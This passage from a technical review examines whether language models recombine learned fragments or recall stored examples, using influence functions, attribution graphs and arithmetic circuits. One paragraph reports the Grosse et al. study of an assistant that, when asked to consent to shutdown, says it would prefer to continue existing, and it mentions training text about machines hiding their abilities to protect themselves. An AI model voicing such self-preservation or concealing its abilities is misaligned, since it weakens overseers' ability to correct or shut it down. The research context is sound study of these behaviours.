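| Held-out combination | Usually wrong, unless training contained a very similar question | Often right, if other training questions used the first fact as a first step and the second as a second step | Right for any two known facts, even if training never joined facts of those kinds |
| Ablation of the shared step | The answer for Lubbock may fail, but answers for Dallas and Houston survive | The flower is lost for all Texas cities, but other facts about them survive | The same, and disabling the joining procedure breaks two-step questions on every subject |
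| Swap of "Texas" for "California" | Still "bluebonnet", or no sensible answer | "California poppy" | "California poppy", and equally reliable for facts of kinds that training never joined |
| Influence over training examples | Mostly a few documents that resemble the whole question | Two groups, on where Lubbock is and on the Texas flower | The same two groups, plus a thin spread over two-step questions on many subjects |
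| Retraining without selected examples | Removing the documents most like the question spoils the answer | Removing documents on the Texas flower spoils it for every Texas city | The same, but removing most practice at joining facts also spoils answers on other subjects |

The predictions in the last two columns often agree, because a model with a general rule still has to store the facts. Swapping in "California" can't distinguish them if the model often answered two-step questions about states in training. Researchers would need facts that had never served as steps in a longer question. For example, they could use only plain statements to teach the model which insect pollinates the bluebonnet, then ask which insect pollinates the state flower of Texas. A model with a general way of joining facts should do as well on this question as on more familiar pairs, but a model that depends on particular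 connections between fragments may fail even if it knows both facts.

The table also treats recall and recombination as separate cases, but one model may do both. It might recall the answer for Dallas, which people write about often, and work out the answer for Lubbock in two steps.

### How the tests can mislead

A combination described as held out may still appear in the training data. A search for documents that mention both "Lubbock" and "bluebonnet" would miss one that uses the city's nickname, "Hub City", or the flower's Latin name. Searching only part of the data is even less reliable. If a training set has five billion documents and one in ten million gives the combined answer, there are about 500 such documents, but a search of a million documents chosen at random would miss them all about 90% of the time. Outsiders usually can't search the training data of the leading commercial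 models.

Inventing the facts, as Balesni and colleagues did with Nadia and her favourite language, solves this problem. But researchers often teach invented facts in a short period of extra training, so the model may store them differently from facts that appeared in thousands of documents throughout its training. If it can't combine the invented facts, it may still be able to combine ordinary ones. Training a small model from scratch on an invented world avoids both problems, but a large model may not learn in the same way.

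An ablation can be misleading because retrieval may also use shared components. Lasy and colleagues found that a circuit for continuing recitations of Wikipedia also mattered for memorised code and emails. If a model stored separate links from Lubbock and from Dallas to the bluebonnet, but read both out through the same attention heads, disabling those heads would remove both answers, just as if the model had lost a single shared fact about Texas. To tell these cases apart, researchers should also ask for the capital of Texas and the state flower of Ohio. The model should lose those answers too if the ablation damaged recall in general, but keep them if it removed only the fact about the Texas flower.

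A model may also use two routes at once, as Lindsey and colleagues found for Dallas and Austin. Suppose a two-step route adds 3 points to the score for "bluebonnet" and a stored shortcut adds 2, while the best wrong answer has 1 point in total. If researchers switch off only the two-step route, "bluebonnet" still wins by 2 to 1, and if they switch off only the shortcut, it wins by 3 to 1. Either ablation alone would suggest that the route it removed was unnecessary. If researchers instead swap "Texas" for "California", the two-step route adds 3 points to "California poppy", which beats the shortcut's 2 for "bluebonnet". The answer changes, although the model could have given the original answer from memory alone. The scores of all the candidate answers are therefore more informative than the winning answer.

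A swap may also work for the wrong reason. "California" and "poppy" often occur together, so strongly activating a "California" feature might make "poppy" more likely whatever the question. Researchers can check this by making the same swap in a question about the state's capital. If the model then answers "Sacramento", the feature is probably feeding into the right step in each case.

Even if many answers share a step, the model may not have learned that step in the way the recombined-circuits view requires. It may have learned the link from Texas to the bluebonnet partly from documents about bluebonnets near Dallas. It may also have learned to join cities to state flowers from thousands of quiz questions that required this. The network that learned addition modulo 59, for example, had already practised joining its two fragments. An analysis of the finished model can show that a fragment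 serves several questions, but it can't show which training examples produced it. To find that out, researchers need to control the training data or examine copies of the model saved during training.

Influence estimates can help show how a model produced an output, but the number of influential documents can be misleading. If a model recited the Boat Race passage in McCoy and colleagues' data, which has 56 copies, each copy might account for less than 2% of the output. The influence would look thinly spread even though the model was reciting. Conversely, if only three documents named the Texas flower, most of the influence might fall on those three even if the model had combined circuits. The content of the documents is therefore at least as important as their number. Documents about the Texas flower that never mention a city support recombination, while earlier versions of the same question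 support retrieval.

Retraining doesn't rely on estimates, but it takes a lot of computing and its results can be hard to interpret. Removing a document about Lubbock may have no effect because a near-copy remains. Removing thousands of documents may weaken the model's knowledge of Texas in general. Two training runs on identical data can also differ by chance, so researchers need to repeat each run several times. For comparison, they also need runs that remove an equal number of unrelated documents.

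### Which results would be convincing together

No single result can establish that a model combined fragments learned from separate examples. A correct answer to a held-out question shows only that the model can produce the combination. Ablation and swaps show how the finished model produces the answer, but not which examples it learned this from. Influence estimates and retraining show which examples mattered, but they do not show how the model uses what it learned from them in a forward pass.

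Two results provide less evidence than they seem to when they share a source of error. An ablation and a swap on the same feature can both mislead if researchers have mislabelled it. A held-out test and an influence estimate that rely on the same incomplete search can both miss the document that contained the answer. An ablation combined with a retraining experiment is stronger evidence, because the same mistake is unlikely to affect both.

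The most convincing case for recombination would combine several results from one model and one set of questions. The model would answer questions about Lubbock even though the researchers had written or searched all of its training data and no document contained the combination. Its answer would change to match when they swapped one state for another, and the scores would show that any shortcut contributed little. Retraining without the documents on the Texas flower would remove the answer for every Texas city, while removing the documents most similar to the question would make almost no difference. Together, these results would make it very hard to argue that the model had adapted a stored example. To distinguish recombination from a general rule, the researchers would still have to test kinds of facts that the model had never combined in training.

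All of this is feasible for a small model, but probably not for the systems that produced the proofs of 2026. Those models are not open to outside researchers, and their developers would have to repeat very expensive training runs. The results might also be hard to interpret. If a model retrained without Dunn's papers could not prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, we would know that the original model needed his techniques, but not whether it had copied his arguments or learned steps from them that it could use elsewhere.

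## Whether outputs can be traced to a few training examples

The most direct way to test whether a training example affected an output is to retrain the model without it. Testing each of ten million examples this way would take ten million training runs. An influence function estimates the results from the finished model, without retraining. The method comes from 1970s statistics, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters.

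### How the estimate works

Suppose a model has continued a prompt with a certain text, and f is the log-probability it gives to that text. We want to know how f would change if the training data contained one more copy of some passage z. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Assume that training has brought the parameters θ to a minimum of the total loss, the model's prediction error summed over all passages. At a minimum, the loss has no slope in any direction.
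2. Add z to the data. Its own loss has a slope at θ, the gradient ∇L(z), so the parameters start to move downhill. As they move, the loss on all the other passages rises and pushes back. For a small movement Δθ, the push back is HΔθ, where H is a matrix that records how sharply the total loss curves in each direction.
3. The movement stops when the two forces balance, at HΔθ = −∇L(z). Solving this gives Δθ = −H⁻¹∇L(z).
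4. Multiply the movement by the gradient of f, which measures how sensitive the output is to each parameter. The result is the influence of z:

I(z) = −∇f(θ) · H⁻¹∇L(z).

A model with one parameter shows that the estimate can be close to the result of retraining. Suppose the model guesses a single number w, its loss on each example is half the squared error, and it has trained on 99 examples with an average of 10. Training sets w to 10, where the total loss has a curvature of 99. If we add an example with the value 20, the gradient of its loss at w = 10 is −10, so the formula predicts that w will rise by 10/99, or about 0.101. Retraining on all 100 examples gives w = 10.1, a rise of exactly 0.1.

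H is necessary because the other training data constrain some parameters much more than others. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, the same push moves the model only a hundredth as far in that direction. Without H, the formula only compares two gradients. Grosse and colleagues tried this simpler version on their smallest model, and the passages it ranked highest had no noticeable connection to the output.

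### Inverting a very large matrix

H has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with 810 million parameters it has about 6.6 × 10^17 entries. This makes it too large to store, let alone invert. It may not have an inverse, because many different parameter settings of a large network fit the data equally well. Developers also stop training before the network reaches a minimum.

Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced H with a related matrix, computed by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their final values. They also added a small constant to the diagonal to guarantee that the matrix has an inverse. With these changes, the method predicts how the finished model would shift if it learned a little more from z while staying close to its current parameters and its current predictions on everything else. It no longer predicts the result of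 retraining from the start.

The new matrix is just as large, so they approximated it with a method called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its part of the matrix has 16 trillion entries. But the gradient for each weight is built from the activity of one input and an error signal at one output. If the activities and the error signals vary independently, two small matrices can replace the large one. One has 1,000 rows and describes the inputs, and the other has 4,000 rows and describes the error signals. Together they have 17 million entries, and inverting both is enough to invert the large matrix. The activities and error signals are only approximately independent, so EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along each of the 4 million directions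 that the two small matrices define.

In tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the standard method and far faster when the researchers studied several outputs. The largest remaining computation was the gradient of every candidate passage. Calculating gradients for all the training data would take as much computation as the original training. Grosse and colleagues scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens for most of their experiments and shared the work between dozens of outputs. They considered only the MLP layers and held the attention heads fixed.

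### Many small influences

An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the whole continuation by 1, which multiplies its probability by e, or about 2.7. Grosse and colleagues plotted the influences for eight outputs of the largest model. Influences above 0.1 were rare, and none was above 1. A continuation with a probability of one in a billion has a log-probability of about −21, so even an influence of 1 would account for only a small part of what the model had to learn to make the text likely.

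The influence was also spread very unevenly. In the model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of passages carried between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the output. That top 1% is still far more than a few examples, since it contains 100,000 of the 10 million passages. The percentages are rough because they ignore negative influence. If many passages push an output up or down at random, counting only the upward pushes inflates the total and makes the influence look more thinly spread than it is.

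To check that the method could detect copying, the researchers traced six famous passages that the model could complete, including the opening of *Anna Karenina* and part of the Gettysburg Address. The top 100 results for these passages all contained nearly identical text. For ordinary answers from Anthropic's assistant, the researchers searched the training passages that shared the most words with each answer, where copying should be easiest to find. They found no clear case of a copied sentence, or of a paragraph that followed the same sequence of ideas as a training passage.

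However, the same check shows that a low score is poor evidence against memorisation. The most influential passage for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the one for *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, although it contained the exact sentence. This is probably because the model already gave the sentence such a high probability that another copy could barely raise it. If a model gives a continuation a probability of 99%, nothing can raise its log-probability by more than about 0.01. Many copies in the training data would also share the influence, as with the Boat Race passage. The evidence against copying therefore comes mainly from the content of the influential passages, and much less from their scores.

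### Shared words and shared themes

The content of the influential passages also changed with the size of the model. In the shutdown example, a user asks for the assistant's consent to shut it down, and the assistant replies that it would "prefer to continue existing and learning". For the smallest model, some influential passages shared only wording with this exchange, such as a news article about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing".

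For the largest model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which the crew of a spaceship is about to leave its computer, Hal, behind. Another influential passage described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. These passages shared few words with the response. Grosse and colleagues also translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, and measured how much the top ten English passages influenced the translations. The influence was much stronger in larger models, as we would expect if larger models relied less on wording.

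The contrast was just as clear for a question about how to make a large number of paperclips. For the smallest model, one influential passage was the word "paper" repeated many times, with an influence of 0.91. For the largest model, a passage about machines that might hide their abilities in order to protect themselves had an influence of 0.075.

These results are evidence against the idea that the models paste sentences together, at least at the larger sizes. They are consistent with the models imitating themes, which is how Grosse and colleagues explain the assistant's wish to survive. The researchers found no influential passages about complex plans, and they treat this as weak evidence that the model was not planning. They acknowledge that if it had learned to plan from many examples, the individual examples might not have stood out. The responses came from a larger assistant with additional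 training, while the influence estimates are for smaller models without that training. The estimates show which passages made such a response more likely in the smaller models, and the assistant may have drawn on other passages.

A training passage's influence was surprisingly sensitive to word order. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much made-up training passages would help a model complete it. Rewording a passage made little difference as long as the name came last. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence fell sharply. Deleting the words about the presidency did not change it further, so the remaining influence came only from the name, and the fact itself contributed nothing.

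The same thing happened with translation. One passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, had an influence of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin translation. Its influence fell to 0.030 when the languages were in the opposite order, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin sentences alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest that the lower layers interpret words the model has already read, while the upper layers produce the next ones. Training on a sentence that starts with "Zorald Pfaff" would then change how the lower layers interpret the name without helping the upper layers to produce it. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that stores a relation once and uses it in both directions. It is consistent with storing separate fragments for each direction, as Johnston and colleagues' small models seemed to do when they stored facts twice. But the estimates only cover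 small changes to a finished model, and a full training run might still teach it to connect the two directions.

### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used the same method to compare recalling a fact with working out an answer. They studied two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and scanned 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, for which it wrote out its steps. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did sums like (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one also solved simple equations.

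For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, the answer appeared there twice with the smaller model, both times with the steps in separate documents, and never with the larger one. A lack of answers in the sample doesn't explain this, because for 13 of the 20 sums the researchers found documents that contained one of the steps but ranked below the top 500.

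The same documents tended to influence answers to questions that needed the same procedure. For example, a document that strongly influenced the answer to one slope question usually strongly influenced the answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation. To check whether similar wording was responsible, Ruis and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They found that some of the correlation came from the way the models laid out their steps.

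Many of the shared documents described the procedure itself. One was a JavaScript function that computed (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1), and another was a multiple-choice question about the formula. Documents like these appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one.

In the larger model, however, the top documents had a larger share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones, although we might expect reasoning to draw more evenly on many documents than factual recall does. Individual documents still had less influence on the mathematical answers, relative to how much information the answers contained. Ruis and colleagues say the larger share could be noise, since the top document for the most extreme question was unrelated to it. Alternatively, a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, which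 would spread the influence over all the repetitions.

Ruis and colleagues also could not rule out that the models relied on rare documents outside the sample. They think this is unlikely for such simple mathematics, and the relevance of the documents they did find supports that view.

### What these results leave open

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is "unlike retrieval". Their evidence supports this well if retrieval means finding a finished answer. But under the stored-examples view, a model could also recall a worked slope problem and put in new numbers, and such a model would use the same documents for every slope question too. The researchers found only 20 different documents with the formula or the code in the top 100s, and the larger model used eight of them. It could have learned a general procedure from these documents, or it could be using them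 as a small set of templates.

Comparing tasks might help to separate these explanations. Calculating a slope and calculating (7 − 4) × 7 both involve subtraction. If the smaller model used one subtraction fragment for both, documents that taught subtraction should influence both kinds of question. Yet Ruis and colleagues mostly found no correlation between documents' influence on different kinds of reasoning. This is some evidence against a shared fragment, but the model may have subtracted small numbers so confidently that no further document could help, as with the sentence from *Anna Karenina*.

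We would expect several quite different mechanisms to spread influence thinly over many documents. A subtraction fragment used in thousands of problems is shaped a little by each of them, and so is a general rule. A model with no separate steps could produce the same pattern by averaging thousands of loosely similar passages. Domingos's formula can't distinguish these cases either.

Influence functions also have a limit that is important for the recombined-circuits view. Because they treat the network as linear around its final parameters, they can't represent changes that depend on several parts of the network developing together. Suppose a circuit has two connections in a row, so that its output is *a* × *b* × *x*, and both *a* and *b* start near zero. While *b* is near zero, changing *a* has almost no effect, so an example that could train *a* does little until other examples have raised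 *b*. Once *a* and *b* are both large, an influence function measures only how one more copy of an example would adjust them, so the early examples that made the circuit possible may score close to zero.

Grosse and colleagues therefore expect their method to miss the formation of complex circuits such as induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence. The same limit applies when the formula is used to measure influence on a circuit's activity instead of on the output. Another method, TracIn, compares gradients in several copies of the model saved during training, so it can identify examples that mattered early. But Ruis and colleagues had only the final copy of each model, and in their tests with smaller models, the single-copy version of TracIn was less accurate than EK-FAC.

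### Checking the estimates by retraining

Two studies from late 2026 tested influence functions on models small enough to retrain. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one model on a full dataset and another after removing all the sentences they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a pair of names that express a fact. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, then checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences.

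The results varied widely by property. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten most influential training sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the highest figure was 30%, with the largest training set. For facts, it was 35% on one set of training data and 26% on Wikipedia. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, for example Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Many were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

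Some of these may be errors of the method, but some may reflect how models learn facts. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that contained both names, along with many that contained one, the share of facts that the Wikipedia model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model had to rank a fixed list of answers, so it could sometimes succeed by favouring common ones, and the search may have missed unusual spellings. Still, tracing an answer about Lubbock and the bluebonnet is unlikely to produce two clearly separate groups of documents, one for each fact, even if the model joins the facts in two steps.

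Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied how models learn a grammatical construction from sentences that don't contain it. They trained five small models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they then retrained the models without the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain the full construction.

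Removing the sentences that mattered for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it more than removing 60,000 random sentences of the same length and with similarly common words. This was true of every phenomenon in all five models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that mattered for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points, so the method had not just picked sentences that were useful for everything.

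The influential sentences often had part of the missing structure. One test required the model to prefer "themselves" to "itself" in "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has the plural subject and the reflexive but no clause in between. For the 11 phenomena where the researchers could measure it, influential sentences met the structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random ones. Shared vocabulary mattered much less. Removing the 60,000 sentences whose words best matched the test questions did less damage than removing the influential ones.

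This result is the best support for recombination among the tracing results, because the sentences contained parts of the construction and retraining confirmed that they mattered. Retrieval based on similar wording can't easily explain it. But a general grammatical rule would draw on the same sentences, and Dai and colleagues did not look for the circuits involved. They also removed 2.5% of the training data at once, so the experiment can't show that any single sentence was important.

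The effects of changing the training data may be harder to predict in larger language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting the data. Dai and colleagues warn that the scores do not predict how large the effect of retraining will be. The estimates seem more trustworthy for finding groups of relevant examples than for measuring how much one example contributed.

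### Searching for exact matches

A simpler approach is to look for the model's words in its training data, as McCoy and colleagues did with GPT-2. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) made this fast enough to use during a conversation. It searches all the training data of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. For the largest of these models, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. A search takes about 4.5 seconds for a response of average length.

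The tool is fast because it searches an alphabetical list. The list has an entry for every position in the training data, containing the text from that position onwards. To find the longest match for a piece of the response, the tool looks up where that piece would go in the list. The entry with the longest matching beginning must be directly before or after that place. The tool repeats this from every token in the response, discards matches that lie inside longer ones, and keeps those made up of the rarest words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each.

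In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story with the line "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same words in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In another, OLMo solved a competition problem, and the tool found an exact match in the training data for the line that calculated the number of ways to choose four things from ten. But there are only a few usual ways to write that calculation, so a model that had learned the formula would probably produce the same line as one that had copied it.

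Liu and colleagues warn that a document that matches an output did not necessarily cause it. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the tool to a model's answers to moral questions and found that 86% of the matching tokens were in its intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. A decision is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it and has fewer tokens to match, so this difference does not by itself show that the model copies its reasoning more than its decisions.

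The way the tool displays matches can also be misleading. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), which introduces a successor called SimpleTrace, points out that OLMoTrace joins overlapping matches. If one document contains "the cat sat on" and another contains "sat on the mat", the tool can highlight "the cat sat on the mat" even if no document contains the whole phrase. This would make a combination of two sources look like a copy of one.

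A search can just as easily miss a copy. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a program breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first in the results. The stored-examples view predicts that models will retrieve text and change it slightly, which is what exact matching is worst at detecting. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) also reports that a model may reproduce a text exactly even when a search based on shared runs of tokens would not count that text as part of the training data.

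Text matching and influence functions have different uses, and Barez and colleagues treat them as separate branches of the field, alongside methods that retrain models on many subsets of the data. A text search can cover trillions of tokens and quickly identify a long quotation. An influence function can find a related passage that shares no words with the output, but only among the much smaller number of passages that researchers can practically scan.

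### Building models that are easier to trace

Tracing an output takes less computation in the prototype models that Ley and colleagues built, which choose each token by similarity to groups of training contexts. Only a few prototypes are active for any token, so changing one has little effect on most of the others. The curvature matrix for the prototypes is therefore close to a set of small separate blocks, which are much easier to invert. Ley and colleagues report that tracing an output this way is about 500 times faster than with standard methods that use the same amount of memory.

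The design also lets researchers test an explanation directly, because they can see how much each prototype added to a token's score and switch that prototype off. Ley and colleagues removed unwanted behaviours by suppressing the prototypes behind them, without retraining the model or measurably reducing the quality of its text.

But prototypes explain only the last step, so they can't show whether the earlier layers reached "bluebonnet" through "Texas" or by a direct link from "Lubbock". If most of the score came from the part the prototypes don't capture, they wouldn't explain even the last step.

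## Whether the computation passes through reusable steps

Researchers have to follow the computation through the layers to find out whether a model gets from Lubbock to the bluebonnet through Texas or by a direct link. The most detailed attempts so far use attribution graphs, a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. The Dallas example comes from a companion study, in which Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

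### How researchers make an attribution graph

For the analysis only, the method replaces the neurons in the MLP layers with a much larger set of features, which are easier to label. To explain one next token on one prompt, researchers go through five steps:

1. Train the replacement. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. Training pushes the features to reproduce the original MLP outputs while keeping as few of them active as possible. The largest replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.
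2. Run the real model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each attention head reads from each position. Hold these patterns fixed, along with some scaling factors. Wherever the replacement's MLP output differs from the real one, add the difference back as an "error node". The output now matches the real model's exactly.
3. Calculate the links. With attention fixed, the link from feature s to a later feature t is A = a_s × w, where a_s is the activity of s and w is the strength of the connection. The total input to t is the sum of its incoming links, so a "Texas" feature with an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes exactly 2.
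4. Remove the features and links that barely affect the output. This usually cuts the number of features tenfold and loses about 20% of the explanation. Researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
5. Suppress or replace these groups in the real model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement, which may work differently from the model. Without error nodes, a replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only half the time on a test that left out the easiest predictions. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs agree, but different mechanisms can produce the same output. When Ameisen and colleagues ablated individual features, the effects on later features correlated at 0.72 with the graphs' predictions.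 The predictions were much less accurate many layers after the change.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas", one branch leads from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another leads from "capital" to features that favour naming a capital. Together they activate features for saying "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in turn. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, so the model still named state capitals, but the wrong ones. Suppressing "capital" weakened the features for naming a capital and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital directly, the model no longer continued with a capital. They had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

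The model thus computes which state the question is about separately from what kind of answer it needs. We would not expect this separation if the model had stored a single link from the whole question to "Austin".

In the swap to California, the "California" features came from a question about Oakland, yet they produced "Sacramento" when inserted into the question about Dallas. So the step from a state to its capital works regardless of which city led to the state, as the recombined-circuits view requires. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in features for a place that was not a US state, they had to activate those features more strongly to change the answer. This is slight evidence against a fully general rule for finding capitals, which should work equally well for any place with a capital.

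The graph also contained direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin". Many documents mention both cities, so the model could easily have learned the pair as well as the two separate steps. The swap worked despite this shortcut, so the route through Texas must have a large effect on the answer, at least when researchers activate its features strongly. Almost every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied had several routes in parallel, so for many outputs the model may have partly recalled the answer and partly worked it out.

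### Two routes to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 in one forward pass. One route estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds only the last digit. It uses a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues call the 6-plus-9 feature a lookup table feature, because the model has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits.

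One route narrows the sum to a range, and the other finds its last digit. Together they determine the answer, though neither does alone. If the sum lies between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95, because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. This also takes much less storage than a list of answers, because there are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers below 100 but only 100 ordered pairs of last digits.

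Interventions by Ameisen and colleagues mostly confirmed the two routes. Suppressing the features for rough size left the last-digit route intact. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the estimate of the sum's size remained, and the model answered 98, whose last digit is what it would get by adding 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91 instead of the 92 expected from the same pattern, so they warn against reading too much into such patterns.

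The network needs the lookup step, which recognises particular pairs of numbers, before it can recognise their sum. A feature becomes active when its total input passes a threshold. Suppose a feature received u(a) from the first number and v(b) from the second, and was active whenever u(a) + v(b) was above zero. To recognise every sum equal to 5, it would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so u(1) + v(4) + u(2) + v(3) would be above zero. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four terms, so the feature would also be active for at least one of them, even though their sums are 4 and 6.

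When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Schools teach this method, and the model probably learned to describe it from texts that explain it. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of which circuits it used.

### The same step in a bibliography

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which an observation began at minute 6. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45.

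In another example, the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960 and publishes one volume a year, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The graph for this prediction contained five features that the researchers recognised from plain sums, together with features for when the journal was founded. When they replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

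Changing a feature for adding digits made the model give a wrong year in a citation, with exactly the predicted last digit. This should not have happened if the model had only recalled the citation, so the result is some of the best evidence that a large language model uses the same step in very different settings. However, the citation may not have been new to the model. Every reference to volume 36 of *Polymer* gives the same year, and the training data may have contained many of them. Lindsey and colleagues also could not explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or which numbers to add.

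In these cases the sum leads directly to the output. Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a line of code, "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which it completed with 27. The features for 4 + 5 made "9" a more likely answer, but they also activated later features that used 9 as an intermediate result. Features that detected the type of expression strengthened the second use. One fragment uses the result of another, as in the argument about Lubbock, although they describe this graph only as "suggestive" of a general strategy.

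### Many small heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar method in other models by studying individual neurons, without any replacement. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they analysed four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produced the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for most of the model's accuracy.

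Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one was active because the result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to properties such as the first number being even. Each heuristic raises the scores of many wrong answers too, but the small contributions add up for the right one, 158. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types like these, although a pattern had to fit only about 60% of the prompts that activated a neuron most.

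Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The drop was larger for problems that fitted the pattern than for others. Problems the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. The relevant neurons added less to the score of the correct answer on the problems it got wrong.

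Nikankin and colleagues also examined copies of one model, Pythia-6.9B, saved during training. The earliest copy that was good at arithmetic, saved after 23,000 steps, already relied mainly on the heuristics, and the model gradually added more of them. It did not change suddenly like the network that learned modular addition, though it could have memorised sums before that copy was saved.

They conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers. A heuristic such as "the result is between 150 and 180" covers thousands of problems, so it is too broad to be a stored example, but it is too narrow to be a rule for subtraction. It is closer to a circuit fragment. Many of these fragments work in parallel and add to the same scores, whereas the fragments in the Dallas example form a chain. Ameisen and colleagues found both arrangements in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where simple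 heuristics fed into more precise ones.

This picture may make the models' arithmetic look less general than it is. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, in their part of a multi-organisation review, warn that replacement features can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate pieces. They cite evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry, much as the small network did for modular addition, whereas attribution graphs of the same task show lookup features. Each graph also describes only one calculation, such as 57 + 39, so researchers may need to compare many calculations to see the general method.

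The replacement can't be the whole explanation, because Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in the original neurons. Some features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as one for sums that begin with 9, also don't fit a trigonometric description. The model may represent numbers in a general way and still use a collection of narrow steps to combine them.

### One circuit in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were very similar. One group of features represented smallness, another represented the request for an opposite, and together they activated features for largeness. A separate group tracked the language and turned this result into the word for "large" in that language.

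The researchers could replace each of the three parts without changing the others. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt it was answering. Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, made the model give the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer.

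Features from an English prompt worked in a Chinese one, which should not have happened if the model had learned a separate list of opposites for each language. This reuse is more flexible than the swap from Texas to California, which changed only one part of the computation.

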